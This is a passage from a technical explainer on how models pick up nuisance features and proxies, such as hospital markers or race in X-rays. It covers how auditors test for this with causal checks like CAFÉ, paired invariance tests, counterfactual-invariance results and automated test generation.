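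These were small networks on simple images. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves that augmentation and built-in invariance lead to the same best solutions for deep linear networks with a squared-error loss. It adds that this is generally not true of more complicated networks or other losses, although experiments suggest that nonlinear networks may learn invariance from augmentation with enough data.

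Building a symmetry into a model requires an exact description of the transformation. A quarter turn can be described exactly, but nobody has a formula that converts a Mount Sinai X-ray into the image NIH's scanner would have made of the same patient. The designer must also be sure the transformation never changes the right answer. Moskalev and colleagues left the digit 9 out of their data because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6.

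### Proxies

A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about an excluded feature. If the permitted inputs together determine the excluded feature almost completely, deleting its column removes hardly any information. Fairness researchers call this redundant encoding.

Deleting a feature can achieve little if another feature closely tracks it. In the earlier example, the lung sign and the hospital marker each matched the label in 95% of cases. Suppose the developer deletes the marker but keeps a record of the ward, which matches the marker in 99% of cases and otherwise differs from it at random. The ward then matches the label in 94.1% of cases. The lowest possible expected log loss is 0.199 nats with the sign alone, 0.083 with the sign and the marker, and 0.091 with the sign and the ward. The ward preserves about 93% of the marker's benefit, so ordinary training favors using it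 almost as strongly.

Proxies can be less obvious than a ward. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) argue in *Distill-and-Compare* that excluding race would work only if race were uncorrelated with every other input and every combination of inputs. They consider this unrealistic for any large dataset. In a credit model, for example, income and education would carry information about race.

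Tan and colleagues also point out that racial bias often enters through the labels, which deleting an input does not correct. They think excluding race can even make the bias harder to detect or correct, because it spreads over many correlated features. When race is an input, much of the bias may stay in the effect of that one feature, where an auditor can measure it.

One auditing method trains a transparent model, called a mimic, to reproduce the scores of an opaque one, and deliberately gives the mimic the excluded features as well. In one case, the Chicago Police Department had published 16 features of people in its arrest data, along with a score for each person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The department said that the score used only eight of these features, and that race and sex were among the other eight. The mimic assigned importance to the eight features the department said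 it used and none to the rest.

The flat curve is evidence that race has no direct influence on the score, which supports the department's statement about its inputs, but it provides little evidence about proxies. If a score is a function of eight features other than race, a mimic that reproduces it exactly will show no effect for race, even when one of the eight is nearly a copy of race.

### Images have no column to delete

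With a table, a designer can at least see which columns remain. In an image, no single pixel records the hospital or the patient's race. Text can also reveal a feature indirectly. A job application without a name may still mention a women's football team, suggesting the applicant's gender.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested how much information about race is in medical images by training standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. With three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for each racial group was 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from a different collection. Classifiers trained on chest CT scans and mammograms also did far better than chance.

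Obvious proxies did not explain these results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnostic labels gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Gichoya and colleagues then degraded X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection to find out where the information was.

| Change to the X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
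| Brightest areas clipped to hide bone density | 0.96 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions marked by saliency maps covered | 0.67 or more |

The networks predicted race better than chance even from images of 4 × 4 pixels. In most cases they did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. They still performed well when a filter removed the coarse structure and kept only fine texture, leaving images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it could be impossible to make such a model "colorblind" by removing the features that encode race.

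In the same study, training on data with an equal distribution of diseases gave an AUC of only 0.75. The mix of diseases may therefore contribute more than the test on diagnostic labels suggests, although changing the training set can lower performance for other reasons too.

Other researchers dispute what the networks are detecting. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* could not reproduce such accurate predictions of race using ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models also generalised poorly between institutions, and it attributes their performance to known confounders, characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how sets of X-rays differ, concludes that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors such as how staff take the images. In heart MRI, *An investigation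 into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that race was highly predictable from the images but much less so from outlines of the heart, so most of the information probably lay outside the heart.

Gichoya and colleagues have evidence against a purely technical explanation, because their networks still recognised race when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. The ultrasound result doesn't directly contradict theirs, since standard ultrasound measurements of the heart hardly vary by race. Both anatomy and imaging practice may contribute. The cause matters for prevention, because hospitals could standardise how they take images but can't standardise anatomy. Whatever the cause, omitting race from the records doesn't stop a network from recognising it in the images.

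### Information that a model contains but may not use

Like the earlier network that identified hospitals, a network trained to predict race doesn't show what a diagnostic network uses. An intermediate test is to freeze a diagnostic network, remove its last layer and train a new one to predict race from the features the frozen layers produce. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the Gichoya study, reported an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients on this test.

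Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained the same type of network on the same collection, MIMIC-CXR, and got a much lower figure, 0.64. They used only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and varied the training images by rotating and flipping them. They chose their test patients so that each disease was equally common in each of four racial groups. Any of these choices could explain part of the difference, so neither number is a fixed property of diagnostic networks.

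Sutariya and Petersen also tried removing parts of the image, the nearest equivalent of deleting a column. Covering everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.566 on patients from a different collection, but it also lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs was a better trade-off, lowering the AUC for race to 0.593 and the diagnostic AUC only to 0.738. On new patients from the original collection, neither method changed the AUC for race much.

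It is harder to determine whether diagnostic networks use such information. MIT News (2024) reported that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. One would expect this pattern if the models used race, sex or age as shortcuts, but a correlation across models doesn't show whether any one of them does.

Dermatology offers stronger evidence. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) studied a model that labels visible signs such as redness in photographs of skin. The people who annotated its training images had labelled redness at different rates on dark and light skin, even for the same disease. The odds ratio, where 1 would mean no difference, was 0.17 in the annotations and 0.25 in the model's outputs on new images. The model never received the patient's skin type, so it must have reproduced the pattern from the image,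 possibly from skin colour itself. Tan and colleagues describe the same problem with labels, but here the designer has no skin-type column to delete because the model works from photographs.

### Features that come with a pretrained model

Most developers of image and language models now start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it to their task. The features available to the adapted model come largely from that earlier training, so the developer has no list of features from which to remove one.

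This also complicates the evidence about race. Sutariya and Petersen summarise work by Glocker and colleagues, who compared diagnostic X-ray networks with a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. Both encoded race to about the same degree, so diagnostic training had added little or no information about race. Sutariya and Petersen take this as a sign that the diagnostic networks learned a racial shortcut only to a minor degree, if at all. But it also means that a developer can inherit features that reveal race even when the medical data contain no such correlation. Differences between racial groups were more pronounced in a foundation model, a large pretrained model meant for many tasks, than in a network trained for a single disease.

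### Direct and total influence

The 2026 version of *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra) gives an example in which excluding a feature removes only part of its influence. A lender predicts the risk that an applicant will default on a loan from income, credit score, precise location and commute distance. A new policy forbids the use of precise location, so the lender retrains the model without it. An applicant then moves house. The model no longer has location as an input, but the move changes the commute distance, which changes the predicted risk.

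To define the two kinds of influence, let $M(x)$ be the model's output for a case $x$, and let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be two values of the excluded feature. Write $x^{\text{dir}}_{\theta}$ for the case with the feature set to $\theta$ and everything else frozen. Write $x^{\text{tot}}_{\theta}$ for the case with the feature set to $\theta$ and every input that it affects recomputed. Then

$$\tau_{\text{direct}}(x) = M(x^{\text{dir}}_{\theta_1}) - M(x^{\text{dir}}_{\theta_0}), \qquad \tau_{\text{total}}(x) = M(x^{\text{tot}}_{\theta_1}) - M(x^{\text{tot}}_{\theta_0})$$

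Leaving the nuisance out of the model's inputs makes $\tau_{\text{direct}}$ zero for every case, because the two inputs are identical in every column the model reads. It does not guarantee that $\tau_{\text{total}}$ is zero. If $X(z)$, the input under a different value of the nuisance, includes the changes that the nuisance causes in other inputs, output invariance requires $\tau_{\text{total}}$ to be zero.

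Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose the retrained model ignores the credit score and predicts a default probability of

$$0.10 + 0.002 \times \text{commute in km} - 0.001 \times \text{income in thousands}$$

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a commute of 10 km has a predicted risk of 8%. If she moves to a district with a 35 km commute, her predicted risk rises to 13%. The direct influence of the move is zero, and its total influence is 5 percentage points.

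Now suppose that incomes in the new district are 10,000 lower on average. The average applicant from that district then has a predicted risk 6 points higher than the average applicant from the old one. The extra point comes from the association between location and income, not from any influence of location, since moving to the district doesn't lower anyone's salary.

### How CAFÉ estimates the total influence

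CAFÉ is a method for checking machine unlearning, the process of updating a trained model so that particular data or features no longer affect it. Retraining a model without a column is one way to unlearn a feature. CAFÉ needs only the model's predictions.

1. The user declares which inputs the excluded feature affects, directly or through other inputs. CAFÉ compares two values of the feature, by default both values of a yes-or-no feature or the 10th and 90th percentiles of a continuous one.
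2. From a set of data, CAFÉ fits a rule for each affected input that predicts it from its declared causes.
3. For each test case, it sets the excluded feature to the first value and recomputes the affected inputs in causal order. It preserves what is particular to the case. If an applicant's commute is 3 km longer than the rule predicts, it stays 3 km longer than predicted after the move. Where an input is a category, so that no such remainder exists, CAFÉ averages the model's outputs over several draws that fit the case.
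4. It does the same for the second value and takes the difference between the model's two outputs as the total influence for that case.
5. To locate the influence, it can freeze all the other inputs, which gives the direct influence, or recompute only the inputs along one causal path.
6. It averages the absolute total influence over all cases, so that increases and decreases cannot cancel. It then resamples the cases 1,000 times and flags the model if the fifth percentile of the resampled averages is above zero. A user who can accept a small influence may set a higher threshold.

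The test can never flag a model that always gives the same output for the same input and reads neither the excluded feature nor any feature declared to depend on it. The two inputs being compared are identical in every column the model reads, so the estimate is exactly zero even if the fitted rules are poor.

Mazhar and Galhotra tested CAFÉ on two standard simulated networks of variables whose true influences are known, one about car insurance and one about monitoring hospital patients. They removed a feature with four unlearning methods. Simple retraining without the column left 84% of the feature's influence in the insurance model and 93% in the hospital model. Checks that change only the excluded input, including the attribution method SHAP, measured exactly zero influence for all of these retrained models. CAFÉ flagged all 60 updated models on each network and none of the 15 controls,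 which used neither the feature nor anything downstream of it.

They also measured how well each check ranks features by their remaining influence. Pairwise accuracy is the share of feature pairs that a check puts in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the four unlearning methods, CAFÉ scored 0.92 on one network and 0.93 on the other, while existing checks scored at most 0.71. With some individual unlearning methods, one of those existing checks reached 0.78 on the insurance network.

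The comparison favours CAFÉ in that the true ranking is by total influence, which SHAP and similar checks are not designed to measure, and CAFÉ received the correct causal graph. But the graph alone does not account for CAFÉ's advantage, because a standard statistical adjustment that used the same graph detected only half of the updated models on the insurance network and 2% on the hospital network.

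Mazhar and Galhotra retrained models that predict income from real census records, leaving out a chosen column. Using CAFÉ, they estimated that 32% of the influence of education remained after they removed it, and 27% after they also removed occupation. The estimate for sex was 94%, mostly because a column for family relationship includes the values "husband" and "wife". Nobody knows the true influences in these data, so the percentages depend on the causal order they assumed, with demographics first and working hours and capital last.

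Mazhar and Galhotra tested a nuisance that has no column of its own, the style a scanner gives to chest X-rays. They simulated two hospitals with different scanner styles and trained a network on the images and a record of the hospital. Removing the record cut the hospital's influence on the output from 0.219 to 0.037, though a check of the record alone would have put the remaining influence at zero. They also applied LEACE, which prevents any linear classifier from identifying the hospital from the network's internal features, but an influence of 0.015 remained. In a control experiment, hospital and scanner style shared a common cause, but the hospital did not affect the style. A linear classifier could still identify the hospital with an AUC of 0.724, although the hospital had no influence on the output. So how easily a classifier can identify a nuisance from a network's features is a poor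 guide to whether the network's output depends on it.

### What the user must supply

The user of CAFÉ has to specify which inputs are downstream of the excluded feature and what else affects those inputs. CAFÉ's answer depends on these causal relations, but it does not discover them itself. Specifying them is easy when, for example, the lender's own software computes commute distance from location, because the relation is in the code. For the census data, a rough ordering of the variables was enough to detect the remaining influence.

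A missing link in the declaration is more dangerous than a false one, because CAFÉ does not test undeclared paths. When Mazhar and Galhotra added a false link from the excluded feature to an input that the controls used, CAFÉ wrongly flagged 93% of the controls on one network and 80% on the other. A user can investigate a false alarm, and the analysis by path identified the false link each time. Deleting the link to the most influential downstream input caused no missed detections in their experiments, but only because other declared paths still carried some influence.

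The average can also hide a problem if the user allows a tolerance. In one constructed example, two paths carried influences of +0.53 and −0.50 after retraining. These nearly cancelled, so the model would have passed under a modest tolerance, but a later change to either path could have exposed a large dependence.

For images, the user needs a way to change the nuisance feature in a picture while keeping everything else the same. The simulated scanners differed in only two parameters, which CAFÉ estimated from 64 calibration scans. No comparable method exists for race in a real X-ray. The next section covers how to produce and check altered inputs.

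### Which proxies should go

Removing everything that correlates with the nuisance can remove the core feature too. In the example of the lung sign and the hospital marker, the two agree in 90.5% of cases, only because each agrees with the label. A developer who deleted every input correlated with the marker would delete the sign. Even a perfect classifier's output would match the marker 95% of the time.

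CAFÉ avoids this by counting only causal influence. When it changes an applicant's location, it leaves her income unchanged, because the declared graph links income to location only through a common cause. This suits a rule meant to stop moving house from affecting a loan, but it suits other purposes less well. If the lender banned location because it reveals the racial make-up of a neighbourhood, the ban may have been meant to prevent the extra point of risk that comes through income.

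Tan and colleagues do count income as a carrier of racial bias. The two views can be reconciled, because a user who treats race as the excluded feature can declare that race affects income, for instance through discrimination in hiring, and CAFÉ would then include that path. But that declaration is a claim about society, and the test result depends on it.

CAFÉ treats every causal path from the excluded feature as forbidden, but Mazhar and Galhotra note that some work on causal fairness regards certain paths as permissible. For example, a long commute may make default more likely by using up money that could have gone towards the loan. Commute distance would then arguably be a core feature, even though location affects it. The lender would have to decide whether it objects to any use of location or only to certain uses.

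Whatever the lender decides, it needs a record of the excluded feature to check whether that feature still influences the model. A developer can include the feature in the test data without using it as a model input. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections include patients' self-reported race where possible, so that researchers can audit models by race.

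## Changing the nuisance and comparing the outputs

A developer can check whether a model responds to a nuisance by changing only the nuisance in an input and comparing the model's outputs on the two versions. This paired test measures output invariance directly, even when the nuisance never varies in the available data. The difficulty is making the second version of each input.

### The procedure

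1. Name the nuisance and the values to compare, for example an X-ray with a hospital's marker and the same X-ray without it. If the nuisance should have no total influence, the inputs that it affects must change along with it.
2. Collect base inputs and make a partner for each that differs only in the nuisance. Have people check a sample of the pairs.
3. Run the model on both members of every pair with the same settings. If the model can answer the same input differently on different runs, also run it twice on unedited inputs, to see how often its decision changes by chance.
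4. Compare the decisions, and also the probabilities behind them. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the decision changes:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_i) \ne \hat y(x_i')\right]$$

5. Choose a tolerance before seeing the results, such as a flip rate below 1% and no change in probability above 0.1.
6. Report the flip rate with its uncertainty and the number of independent pairs.

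### From software testing to CheckList

Software engineers developed this kind of test for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. A tester can run the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program contains an error. The program could still be wrong when they match, because it may make the same mistake both times.

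Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form of such a rule as

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

If the inputs are related by $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs must be related by $\mathcal{R}_o$. In the paired test, $\mathcal{R}_i$ means that the two inputs differ only in the nuisance, and $\mathcal{R}_o$ means that their outputs are equal.

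*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language software with CheckList, a method and tool for building tests of specific abilities. CheckList's invariance tests make a change that should preserve the label. One test replaced place names in tweets to airlines, for example changing "Cuba" to "Canada", because the destination doesn't affect whether a tweet is a complaint. Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 20.8% of these cases and Amazon's on 14.8%. These figures date from November 2019 and don't describe current products. CheckList counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, which excluded tiny movements across a threshold.

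### The paired test on models A and B

In the earlier example, model A uses only a sign in the lungs and model B uses only a hospital's marker. They have the same accuracy, but the paired test distinguishes them completely. The table also includes a model that combines both clues optimally and one that always answers "no pneumonia".

| Model | Accuracy | Decisions that flip when the marker changes | Change in probability when the marker changes | Decisions that flip when the sign changes |
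|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sign only) | 95% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| B (marker only) | 95% | 100% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Combined | 95% | depends on ties | 0.50 | depends on ties |
| Always "no pneumonia" | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The combined model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.997 when the sign and the marker are both present, and 0.5 when the marker is removed. When both are absent, the probability is 0.003, and adding the marker raises it to 0.5. The probability therefore moves by about 0.5 on every pair, but the flip rate depends on how the model decides ties at exactly 0.5. No decisions flip if it follows the sign, and all of them flip if it follows the marker. If it calls every tie pneumonia, decisions flip for the half of patients who lack the sign.

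The problem can occur without an exact tie, which is rare in practice. If the sign matched the label in 96% of cases instead of 95%, the combined model's decision would always follow the sign. The flip rate for the marker would be zero, although changing the marker would still move the probability by 0.44. The model would pass CheckList's rule, which counts only a change of label as a failure. Yet a hospital that ranked patients by risk, or treated only those above 90%, would make different decisions depending on the marker. The tester should therefore compare probabilities as well as decisions.

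A model that gives the same output for every input passes any invariance test, so the tester must read the flip rate together with accuracy. Veitch and colleagues produced such a model by accident when they penalised a language classifier too strongly for depending on a nuisance. Its accuracy was zero on at least one combination of label and nuisance value.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) combines invariance tests with sensitivity tests by comparing how automatic reviewers respond to edits that leave a paper's reasoning sound and to edits that damage it. Human annotators checked that the damaging edits affected soundness, were plausible and were minimal. The reviewers in this study failed to detect the faulty reasoning.

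### How many pairs are enough

If the edit is valid and the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single flip proves that the model depends on the nuisance. Evidence that it doesn't depend on the nuisance requires many pairs. If the true flip rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no flips in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the flip rate:

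$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 pairs without a flip, the upper bound on the flip rate is just under 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a flip. If some pairs do flip, the formula given earlier for the standard error of an error rate also applies to the flip rate.

These formulas require independent pairs. Suppose a tester makes ten edits to each of 30 patients' X-rays, and all ten edits of a patient's image tend to give the same result. If they always do, there are only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound after no flips is 9.5%. Three hundred sentences from one template have the same problem. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, found this kind of error in tests on surgical video, where many frames come from the same operation. Ignoring that structure can understate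 the uncertainty and change which algorithm ranks first.

### What invariance implies about ordinary data

Because altered inputs are hard to make, researchers have also looked for evidence of invariance in unaltered data. Veitch and colleagues show that a model has output invariance (which they call counterfactual invariance) exactly when its output depends only on $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the input that the nuisance $Z$ does not affect. An invariant model's outputs must therefore follow a certain statistical pattern in unaltered data, which depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

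In the X-ray example the label causes the input, because pneumonia changes the lungs. An invariant model must then satisfy

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

which means that the output is independent of the nuisance among cases with the same label. Among patients with pneumonia, its outputs must have the same distribution whether or not the image has a marker, and likewise among patients without pneumonia.

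The input causes the label when, for instance, people read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. Suppose the nuisance is the review's sentiment, and that sentiment and votes are linked by a common cause. For example, book buyers may write happier reviews and also vote more generously. An invariant model must then satisfy

$$f(X) \perp Z$$

without any division by label.

In the first case, the state of the lungs is related to the hospital only through the illness, so comparing patients with the same diagnosis removes the relation. In the second, comparing reviews with the same label can make the quality of the writing related to sentiment, even if the two are unrelated among all reviews. Among reviews that readers voted helpful, a negative review probably earned its votes by being informative, while a positive one may have received them because book buyers vote generously.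 If the link between sentiment and votes is instead purely spurious and comes from how someone selected the data, the first condition applies again.

Changing the marker never changes Model A's output, but the model still fails the second, mismatched condition. The marker is correlated with pneumonia, so Model A predicts pneumonia for 90.5% of patients whose image has a marker and 9.5% of the others. It passes the first condition, which is the right one for X-rays.

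Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon clothing reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" so that their spelling carried information about the rating, then trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. To test the models, they switched the spellings and counted how often the predicted label changed. Reviewers write their text to explain their rating, so the first condition is the right one. Penalising violations of it reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and lowered accuracy when it was strong enough to reduce the share at all. In another test on reviews, the penalty for the wrong condition made a model more sensitive to the nuisance.

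They also prove that, under certain causal assumptions, the invariant model with the lowest loss on the training distribution has the lowest loss of any invariant model on distributions where only the spurious link has changed. This model isn't always the best overall, because an invariant model ignores everything the nuisance affects, including information that is useful on every distribution. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful.

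### Why independence does not prove invariance

A model can pass the right independence check and still change its output on every pair. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example with two independent coin flips, $Z$ and $U$. The output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the value of $Z$, the output is 1 half the time, so it is independent of $Z$. But changing $Z$ while $U$ stays the same always changes the output. The independence check doesn't detect this because it compares groups, and the changes from 0 to 1 cancel those from 1 to 0.

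Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions places any limit on the flip rate. In their simplest case, an output that equals 1 in half of cases for each value of the nuisance can have any flip rate from 0% to 100%.

High accuracy does limit how often changing the marker can flip a decision. Suppose patients with the same diagnosis are comparable across hospitals, and a model is right on 95% of patients in every combination of diagnosis and marker. If the diagnosis has two possible values, a decision can flip only when the model is wrong on one member of the pair, so at most 5% + 5% = 10% of pairs can flip. For a model that is right on 70% of patients in each group, the limit is 60%, which is hardly useful. Accuracy by group can therefore be evidence that an accurate model is nearly invariant to the marker, as long as the patients are comparable.

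Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only exactly invariant functions are those that use nothing the nuisance affects. If the nuisance affects every input, only constant functions are invariant. A scanner affects every pixel of an X-ray, so a developer who demands exactly zero change may be demanding a useless model. There are special exceptions, such as the symmetric networks described earlier, which ignore quarter turns without being constant. For most other nuisances, a small tolerance is more realistic.

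### Edits that change more than the nuisance

A flip is evidence against a model only if the edit did not change the core feature. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on three language models, using 36 kinds of rule. Most of these rules require the answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase or a typing error. The models broke the rules 18% of the time on average. The researchers examined 937 of the violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real errors. If that sample is representative, the rate of real errors is closer to 11% than 18%.

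Most of the false alarms occurred because it is hard to edit language without changing its meaning, and using a language model to make the edits didn't remove them. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind these tests, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task, so a tester can't estimate that share once and apply it to every kind of edit.

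Photographs are at least as difficult to edit. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor that follows text instructions to change the apparent sex of people in two public collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators judged each original and its edited version, and the researchers kept only the pairs that at least three accepted. They discarded about 68% of the CelebA pairs, leaving 230 of 720, and about 77% of the LFW pairs, leaving 144 of 632.

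Five other annotators then checked the remaining pairs and found that the edit had changed the apparent sex correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Averaged over the features they checked, it had preserved hair colour and smiling in 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs. These features mattered because the classifiers under test had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW.

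| Classifier | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ordinary training | 95.5% | 10.3% |
| Blond hair, penalty for differences within pairs | 94.1% | 2.5% |
| Smiling, ordinary training | 90.9% | 18.1% |
| Smiling, penalty for differences within pairs | 89.8% | 9.2% |

With so few pairs, the flip rates for ordinary training have standard errors of about 2 percentage points for blond hair and 3 for smiling. The remaining bad edits add uncertainty. If 4% of the CelebA pairs are invalid, the flip rate on the valid ones could be anywhere from 6.5% to 10.7%, depending on how many of the invalid pairs flipped. The filtering also limits the results to photographs the editor can handle, which may not be typical.

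The penalty made the classifiers less sensitive to the edit but didn't make them classify men and women more equally. Among people with the same true label, the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gave a particular answer rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points for blond hair and from 7.7 to 8.7 points for smiling. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but aren't caused by a beard or jawline. The edit doesn't change hair length, so a classifier can rely on it heavily and still pass the paired test.

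This difference does not contradict the theorem of Veitch and colleagues, by which an invariant model in this setting should show none. The theorem assumes that, among cases with the same label, the parts of the input unaffected by the nuisance have no other link to it. Hair length violates this assumption, which Veitch and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. The paired test is therefore enough for a tester who objects only to the use of beards and jawlines, but one who objects to any difference between the sexes should also compare the groups directly.

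### Edits that leave traces or fail

Editing an image may leave unnatural traces, and the model may respond to those traces instead of the nuisance. To control for this, the tester can pass the original through the editor with an instruction to change nothing, then compare the edited image with this result instead of the original. Both images then contain the editor's traces, so a difference between the model's outputs is more likely to come from the nuisance.

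Researchers who build image editors use such a null edit to measure quality. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) measures how much a null edit changes the image, whether a real edit changes the intended attribute, whether other attributes stay the same, and whether the results resemble real images. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) adds a reversibility check, which applies the opposite edit and compares the result with the original. It also warns that a null edit has no clear meaning for some editors, which need the attributes to change and the attributes to preserve as inputs. Good scores on these measures don't guarantee that an individual pair is good, so people should still look at a sample.

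An image editor can also fail to make the requested change. It learns from photographs that contain the same correlations as the classifier's training data, and it may avoid rare combinations. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attempt to add beards to female faces, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The flip rate was only 1.27%, because the editor mostly preserved the original features. The paper treats this as appropriate for its purpose, since the images stay close to the data. In a paired test it would be a serious fault, because any model produces nearly identical outputs for two nearly identical images. Ordinary test data also lack these rare combinations, so the editor would fail where the paired test is most useful.

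### Values and combinations that nobody tried

The paired test covers only the nuisance values the tester includes. Ribeiro and colleagues ran simple sentences such as "I am a black woman" through several sentiment models, varying the group. The commercial models always rated them neutral, which the researchers took to mean only that the models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". One of the research models always rated the sentence negative when the word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive for words such as "Asian" and "straight". A tester who compared only "Asian" with "straight" would have seen no change in that model's rating.

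The test can also miss nuisances that act together. Suppose all images from one hospital share a marker, a typeface and a greyscale setting that images from elsewhere lack, and a model predicts pneumonia whenever at least two of the three are present. Every real image has either all three or none, so changing only one would never change the prediction, and three separate paired tests would each give a flip rate of 0%. Changing all three together would give a flip rate of 100%.

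Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because twenty nuisances with two values each form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. The tester can instead start by changing everything that varies with the hospital at once. If the output changes, the tester can then change smaller groups of features to find the ones responsible.

### Generating the pairs automatically

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, automated much of this work for images in a system called Detect. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of adjustable channels, many of which control a recognisable property such as lighting or the shape of the eyebrows. To test a classifier that detects glasses, Detect works as follows:

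1. It generates a face and estimates which channels have the greatest effect on the classifier's raw output, the score before conversion to a probability.
2. It changes those channels one at a time, in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence.
3. It keeps the changes that lower the raw output by more than 40%.
4. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compares the images before and after each change and judges whether the change concerned the glasses. If it did not, Detect records the channel as spurious.

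Chen, Weissl and Stocco applied this to two accurate classifiers. The first was a ResNet50 that they trained fully on the task. The second was SWAG, a vision transformer that they chose for its reported robustness to spurious features. They left its main layers unchanged.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential changes that concerned the glasses | 329 | 55 |
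| Influential changes that did not | 86 | 113 |
| Share of influential channels that were relevant | 0.65 | 0.41 |

ResNet50 and SWAG differed in accuracy by about half a point, but 21% of the changes that influenced ResNet50 were irrelevant, compared with 67% for SWAG. The irrelevant features that influenced ResNet50 were details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while those that influenced SWAG were broader properties such as face width and lighting.

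Detect looks for the channels to which a classifier is most sensitive and pushes them in the most harmful direction, so these percentages don't show how often an ordinary change of lighting would flip a decision. The comparison also leaves out channels that influenced only one image. That removed 356 of SWAG's 524 influential inputs but only 133 of ResNet50's 548, so the true gap between the classifiers could be larger or smaller.

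Detect's channels are not perfectly separate either, so changing one can alter several properties of a face. If a change clearly affects the glasses and slightly affects something else, Detect counts it as relevant, which may hide some spurious dependence. Whether a feature is relevant can also be debatable. Frame style was among ResNet50's top spurious features, although a glasses detector arguably should use the frames. Chen and colleagues consider general vision-language models too unreliable to judge relevance in specialised subjects such as medical images, so an expert would still have to decide which changes should not matter.

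## Searching for nuisance features that nobody has named

A tester must think of a nuisance feature, such as a hospital's marker, before changing it and comparing the model's outputs. Researchers have built tools meant to find nuisance features that nobody has thought of. Some map the parts of an input that affect the output, some search for groups of cases with many errors, and others examine the features inside a network. The best way to check such a tool is to plant a dependence in a model and see whether the tool finds it.

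### How attribution maps score an input

To make an attribution map, an investigator gives a trained model and one input to a method that scores each pixel or word. The method usually displays the scores as an image, with high scores in bright colours. A person then decides whether any of the high-scoring pixels or words should be irrelevant.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. It can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. If a marker has already made a model certain, fading the marker slightly changes almost nothing. Expected Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on the way from a reference image $x'$ to the actual image $x$. The score of pixel $i$ is

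$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

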